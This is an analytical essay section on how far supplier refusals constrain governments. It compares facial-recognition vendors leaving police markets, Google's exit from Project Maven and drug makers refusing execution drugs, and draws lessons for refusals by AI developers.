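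Developers may stop publishing their best models once they can earn more by selling access. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta gave away the first Llama because it had started late and had no other way to attract attention to a model that was clearly behind. In Xu and colleagues' model, a developer restricts openness when it has a good chance of keeping its customers, because what it publishes can also help them move to a rival. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed fits this pattern. OpenAI is a partial exception because it released the open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025 but kept its best models closed.

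If this pattern continues, the best open-weight models will usually come from companies trying to catch up, and the leaders will stay some months ahead. A leading developer's refusal could then delay a government use that needs the best model, provided the other leaders also refused. For other uses, a refusal would not constrain the government for long, even if frontier development costs keep rising, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling.

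## Refusals in markets with many suppliers, few and one

American police forces, the Pentagon and state prisons have all lost suppliers that objected to what they were doing. When IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped offering facial recognition to the police in 2020, the police could choose among dozens of other companies. When Google left a drone project in 2018, the Pentagon could turn to a handful of other large technology companies. When the maker of an anaesthetic used in executions stopped producing it in 2011, the prisons had no other American source. If the number of suppliers alone determined how effective a refusal was, the refusal over executions should have been by far the most effective.

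### Facial recognition and the police

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM's chief executive told members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Two days later, Amazon barred the police from using its Rekognition software for a year. The next day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights", as Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union recounts. Civil rights groups had been asking Amazon to stop supplying the police since May 2018, so public anger over the killing probably determined the timing, and it made the three decisions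 about as closely correlated as refusals ever are.

The police lost very little because they mostly bought facial recognition from specialists. Michigan's state police, for example, used a system from DataWorks Plus that ran algorithms by the Japanese company NEC and by Rank One Computing, and hundreds of agencies had tried Clearview AI, which searches photographs it has collected from the web. None of these companies joined the refusal. Microsoft said it was not selling facial recognition to the police at the time, so it was only promising not to start. Amazon made an exception for organisations that use Rekognition to find missing children and victims of trafficking. A sheriff's office that had relied on Rekognition had to find another vendor or do without, but most forces had nothing to replace.

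The police don't seem to have ended up with worse software either. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests such software, published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. It described one from NEC as the most accurate it had evaluated on many measures. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition, so the tests don't show how it compared. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces far more often than white ones. The refusals didn't fix this, because the police could keep using other companies' software with the same fault.

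Some cities and states limited the police themselves. San Francisco banned city departments from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Boston did the same in June 2020. That October, Vermont banned police use statewide unless the legislature allowed it. San Francisco's police can't avoid the ban by switching vendors, but it doesn't apply to the FBI or to police in neighboring towns.

Amazon had hoped that its one-year moratorium would give Congress time to pass national rules. Congress had not done so by May 2021, when the company extended the moratorium "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The Sun Journal reported that lawmakers had by then proposed only limited federal regulations.

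### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and Google was an early partner (CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). Google's software helped analysts distinguish people and objects in drone footage. Almost 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work, fearing it would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*). In 2018 Google decided to let the contract lapse and promised not to use AI for weapons.

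Google was one of several contractors on Project Maven. According to Wikipedia's *Project Maven* article, at least 21 companies have taken part, and one of them, ECS Federal, has been the main support contractor since 2017. If this is right, the Pentagon had to replace Google's share of the work when Google left, rather than find a new company to run the project.

Accounts differ on which companies replaced Google on Project Maven. CSIS says Palantir stepped in shortly after Google left, and The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) reported the same that December. But Jack Poulson of the research group Tech Inquiry found records of Maven-related work at Microsoft from 2019, worth $30 million, and at Amazon from 2020, worth $20 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson therefore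 questions the claim that Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril "took over" from Google. On either account, the Pentagon had other large companies working on Maven within about two years, and probably much sooner.

Amazon and Microsoft were helping the military identify objects in aerial footage in the same year they refused to provide facial recognition to the police, so a company's refusal to supply one government customer is a poor guide to what it will sell to another.

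There is no public comparison of Google's software with whatever replaced it, but the project survived Google's refusal. It also survived the loss of a start-up that, as Wingfield and Gold report in *Apple Ends AI Startup’s Work on ‘Project Maven’ After Acquisition*, stopped working on Maven after Apple bought it. The Pentagon later certified Palantir as the only possible supplier of the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project. Poulson quotes the Pentagon's justification that competing systems would need "dozens, if not hundreds, of additional data integrations". Several companies could have taken on the job in 2018, but in the Pentagon's judgment only Palantir could do it by the time of the certification. Palantir could cause far more disruption by refusing now than Google did when the project was about a year old, because so much other software connects to Palantir's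 product.

Google's refusal ended after less than seven years, when it dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that after its classified agreement with the Pentagon in 2026, Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. In 2018 its employees warned that military work would be bad for business, but Google could now argue that declining it would carry legal and business risks.

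### Execution drugs

For years, US states usually executed prisoners with three drugs: the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, a paralytic to stop the breathing, and potassium chloride to stop the heart. Of the 35 states that used lethal injection, 34 relied on sodium thiopental, and the drug company Hospira was its only American maker, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011).

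Hospira refused to supply thiopental partly because Italy would not let the company export the drug from there if prisons might use it for executions. In a statement of 21 January, Hospira said that the Italian authorities wanted it to control the product "all the way to the ultimate end user" (quoted in DrBicuspid's *Politics prompt permanent end to U.S. Pentothal production*, 2011). The company could not promise that, so it left the market altogether. Surgical patients also lost the drug, which American anaesthetists still considered a first choice in many cases, including for some elderly and obstetric patients (AORN's *Anesthesiologists "Extremely Troubled" by Sodium Thiopental Shortage*). American officials could not have solved the problem by taking over Hospira's US factories, because none of them could make thiopental.

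States had started looking for substitutes before Hospira left, because a shortage in 2010 had delayed executions in California and Oklahoma. Arizona and California sought foreign suppliers, and Nebraska obtained thiopental from India. Oklahoma switched to pentobarbital, a barbiturate that vets use to put animals down. Ohio announced within days of Hospira's decision that it would use pentobarbital alone, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2011).

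Then the makers of the substitutes refused as well. Lundbeck, the Danish company that made pentobarbital, asked states not to use it on prisoners and restricted its distribution, according to Diario Libre's *Pentobarbital, el fármaco bajo escrutinio en EE. UU* (2026). Unlike Hospira, it tried to block the drug's use in executions while still supplying hospitals. In 2016 Pfizer, which had bought Hospira the year before, closed the last open-market source of approved drugs for executions. The drug makers had formed a common front, which AI employees asked their own companies to do a decade later.

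### How the states kept going

Some states turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and can sell products that the Food and Drug Administration has not approved. Executions need so little of the drug that one small willing supplier can defeat a refusal by all the large ones. Associated Press' *Pentobarbital, the Drug Used in Tennessee's Failed Execution* (2026) describes protocols that use at most two 5-gram doses of pentobarbital. At that amount, all 47 US executions in 2025 would have needed less than half a kilogram in total.

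Such suppliers often want to stay anonymous, and many states have passed laws that hide their names. In Tennessee, one supplier stopped communicating with the prison department in 2024 after its identity came out. CBS News' *Tennessee moves to prevent Christa Pike's attorneys from examining drug* reports that a department employee said in an affidavit that the state probably couldn't replace its current source if it lost it. Tennessee had a reason to stress this risk, since it was trying to keep a prisoner's lawyers from inspecting the drug, but the earlier supplier's withdrawal makes the claim believable.

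Other states tried different drugs, with worse results. Several replaced the anaesthetic with midazolam, a sedative. In July 2014 Arizona took almost two hours to kill Joseph Wood with midazolam and an opioid. In 2015 the Supreme Court nonetheless allowed Oklahoma to keep using midazolam. The Associated Press notes that new drug combinations have led to violent reactions and prolonged deaths, although most failed executions result from trouble inserting the needle. Such trouble may explain why Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital in Tennessee on 30 September 2026. Her lawyers think the drug never properly entered her bloodstream, which would make her case weak evidence about the drug's quality.

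A few states stopped depending on drugs. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024. Louisiana followed in 2025 with its first execution after 15 years of being unable to get the drugs, according to Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*. South Carolina, which had also stopped executions because it could not get drugs, turned to pentobarbital in 2024 and executed three men by firing squad in 2025. The first of them chose it over injection and the electric chair, so the state did not use it only as a last resort. Idaho made the firing squad its main method in a law of March 2025 (Scripps News' *A look at the history of firing squad executions in the US*).

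The federal government has since done the same. In April 2026 the Justice Department reinstated pentobarbital for executions and told the Bureau of Prisons to add other methods, such as the firing squad, for use if it can't get the drug, according to JURIST's *US Department of Justice announces decision to resume federal executions*. A refusal by drug makers would now achieve much less than one did in 2011.

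Executions by gas or firing squad are still rare. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026) counts 1,666 executions between 1977 and mid-May 2026, of which 1,475 were by lethal injection and 25 by gas or firing squad. Most states kept lethal injection but changed the drugs they used or where they bought them.

### Whether the refusals reduced executions

| Years | Executions in each year |
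|---|---|
| 1999 (the peak) | 98 |
| 2006–2010 | 53, 42, 37, 52, 46 |
| 2011–2015 | 43, 43, 39, 35, 28 |
| 2016–2020 | 20, 23, 25, 22, 17 |
| 2021–2025 | 11, 18, 24, 25, 47 |
| 2026, to 1 December | 40 |

The figures up to 2025 come from the Death Penalty Information Center. The last figure comes from N+'s *Florida Realiza Ejecución 21 y Rompe Récord de Penas de Muerte*. The authorities had scheduled more executions for December.

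Executions fell by more than half in the decade after Hospira's exit, but they had already fallen by more than half between 1999 and 2010, at an average of 6.6 per cent a year. If that rate had continued, there would have been about 25 executions in 2019, the last year before the pandemic, compared with the actual total of 22. This comparison is crude because it starts from a peak, but it suggests that the exit did not have a large national effect. The long decline also had other likely causes. Public support for the death penalty is at its lowest in five decades, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, and juries have become much less willing to impose it, with new death sentences falling from more than 300 a year at their peak to 23 in 2025.

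The rise in executions since 2021 has little to do with suppliers. CBS News' *What's driving the rise in U.S. death row executions in 2025?* (2025) cites political pressure and the end of several moratoriums. Florida alone carried out 19 of the 47 executions in 2025 and 21 of the 40 in 2026. In Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026), the director of the Death Penalty Information Center blames the Trump administration's "enthusiasm" and some state officials for going along with it.

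The refusals had a clearer effect in individual states. A halt as long as Louisiana's 15 years prevents the execution of any prisoner who dies of other causes during it. Ohio, which switched drugs quickly in 2011, has executed nobody since 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, has said that drug companies might stop selling the state other medicines if it used their products to kill prisoners. That possibility gave the makers far more leverage than withholding execution drugs alone, because Ohio needed their other medicines much more than it needed pentobarbital.

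### Changing the method

The prisons found another way to do the job, an option missing from the choice between accepting, switching and coercing. A state wants a result, and the refused product is often only one means to it. Suppose a frontier model would be worth 100 to a ministry that wants to trace smuggling networks, the best open-weight model 30, and a team of analysts with older software 60. If every developer refuses, the ministry loses 40, plus the cost of hiring the analysts. Counting only other models would put the loss at 70. The test for a pivotal developer described earlier also counts only other models as supply, so it overstates a developer's leverage wherever people or older software can do the work.

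How much this matters depends on the use. A military that can't obtain a fully autonomous drone can fly one by remote control, though this takes more pilots and is slower. But no government could hire enough people to read an entire population's messages well. A joint refusal over mass surveillance would therefore leave a state with worse alternatives than the prisons had, as long as it also covered the open-weight models good enough for the task.

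The police and the Pentagon never had to change their methods, because they could replace the companies that refused. Project Maven, for example, continued with other suppliers. Only the refusal of every approved drug maker forced the state to do without the product it wanted, and even that delayed and altered executions without ending them. The lasting limits on the police and the prisons came mostly from city councils, state legislatures, governors and juries. Eleven states have abolished the death penalty in the past 20 years, and a supplier cannot reverse that by agreeing to sell execution drugs.

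### How far the comparison holds for AI

Three American cases can't establish a rule, and they probably make refusals look weaker than they are, because newspapers have no dispute to cover when a refusal leads an official to quietly drop a plan. The cases also differ in more than the number of suppliers. Opponents of the death penalty had the Italian government on their side, whereas Google's employees could put pressure only on Google.

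AI models differ from drugs in ways that mostly weaken a joint refusal. Each execution uses up some of the drug and the rest expires, so a prison has to keep finding willing sellers, whereas a ministry needs to download an open-weight model only once. AI models also improve, while pentobarbital works no better today than it did in 2010. If a willing developer's model is inadequate this month, it may be good enough by next spring. A state would rarely have to wait as long for an AI system able to do a fixed task as the 15 years Louisiana waited between executions.

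AI developers have one advantage over drug makers. Hospira could not keep its drug out of prisons after selling it to someone else. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off a customer at any time and can exclude one use without withdrawing the product from everyone.

Secrecy can help a state in either market. Tennessee hides its supplier's name because it has lost a supplier to exposure before, and a classified contract can similarly conceal what an AI company has agreed to do. Google employees protested against Project Maven only after Gizmodo reported in 2018 that their company was secretly working on it.
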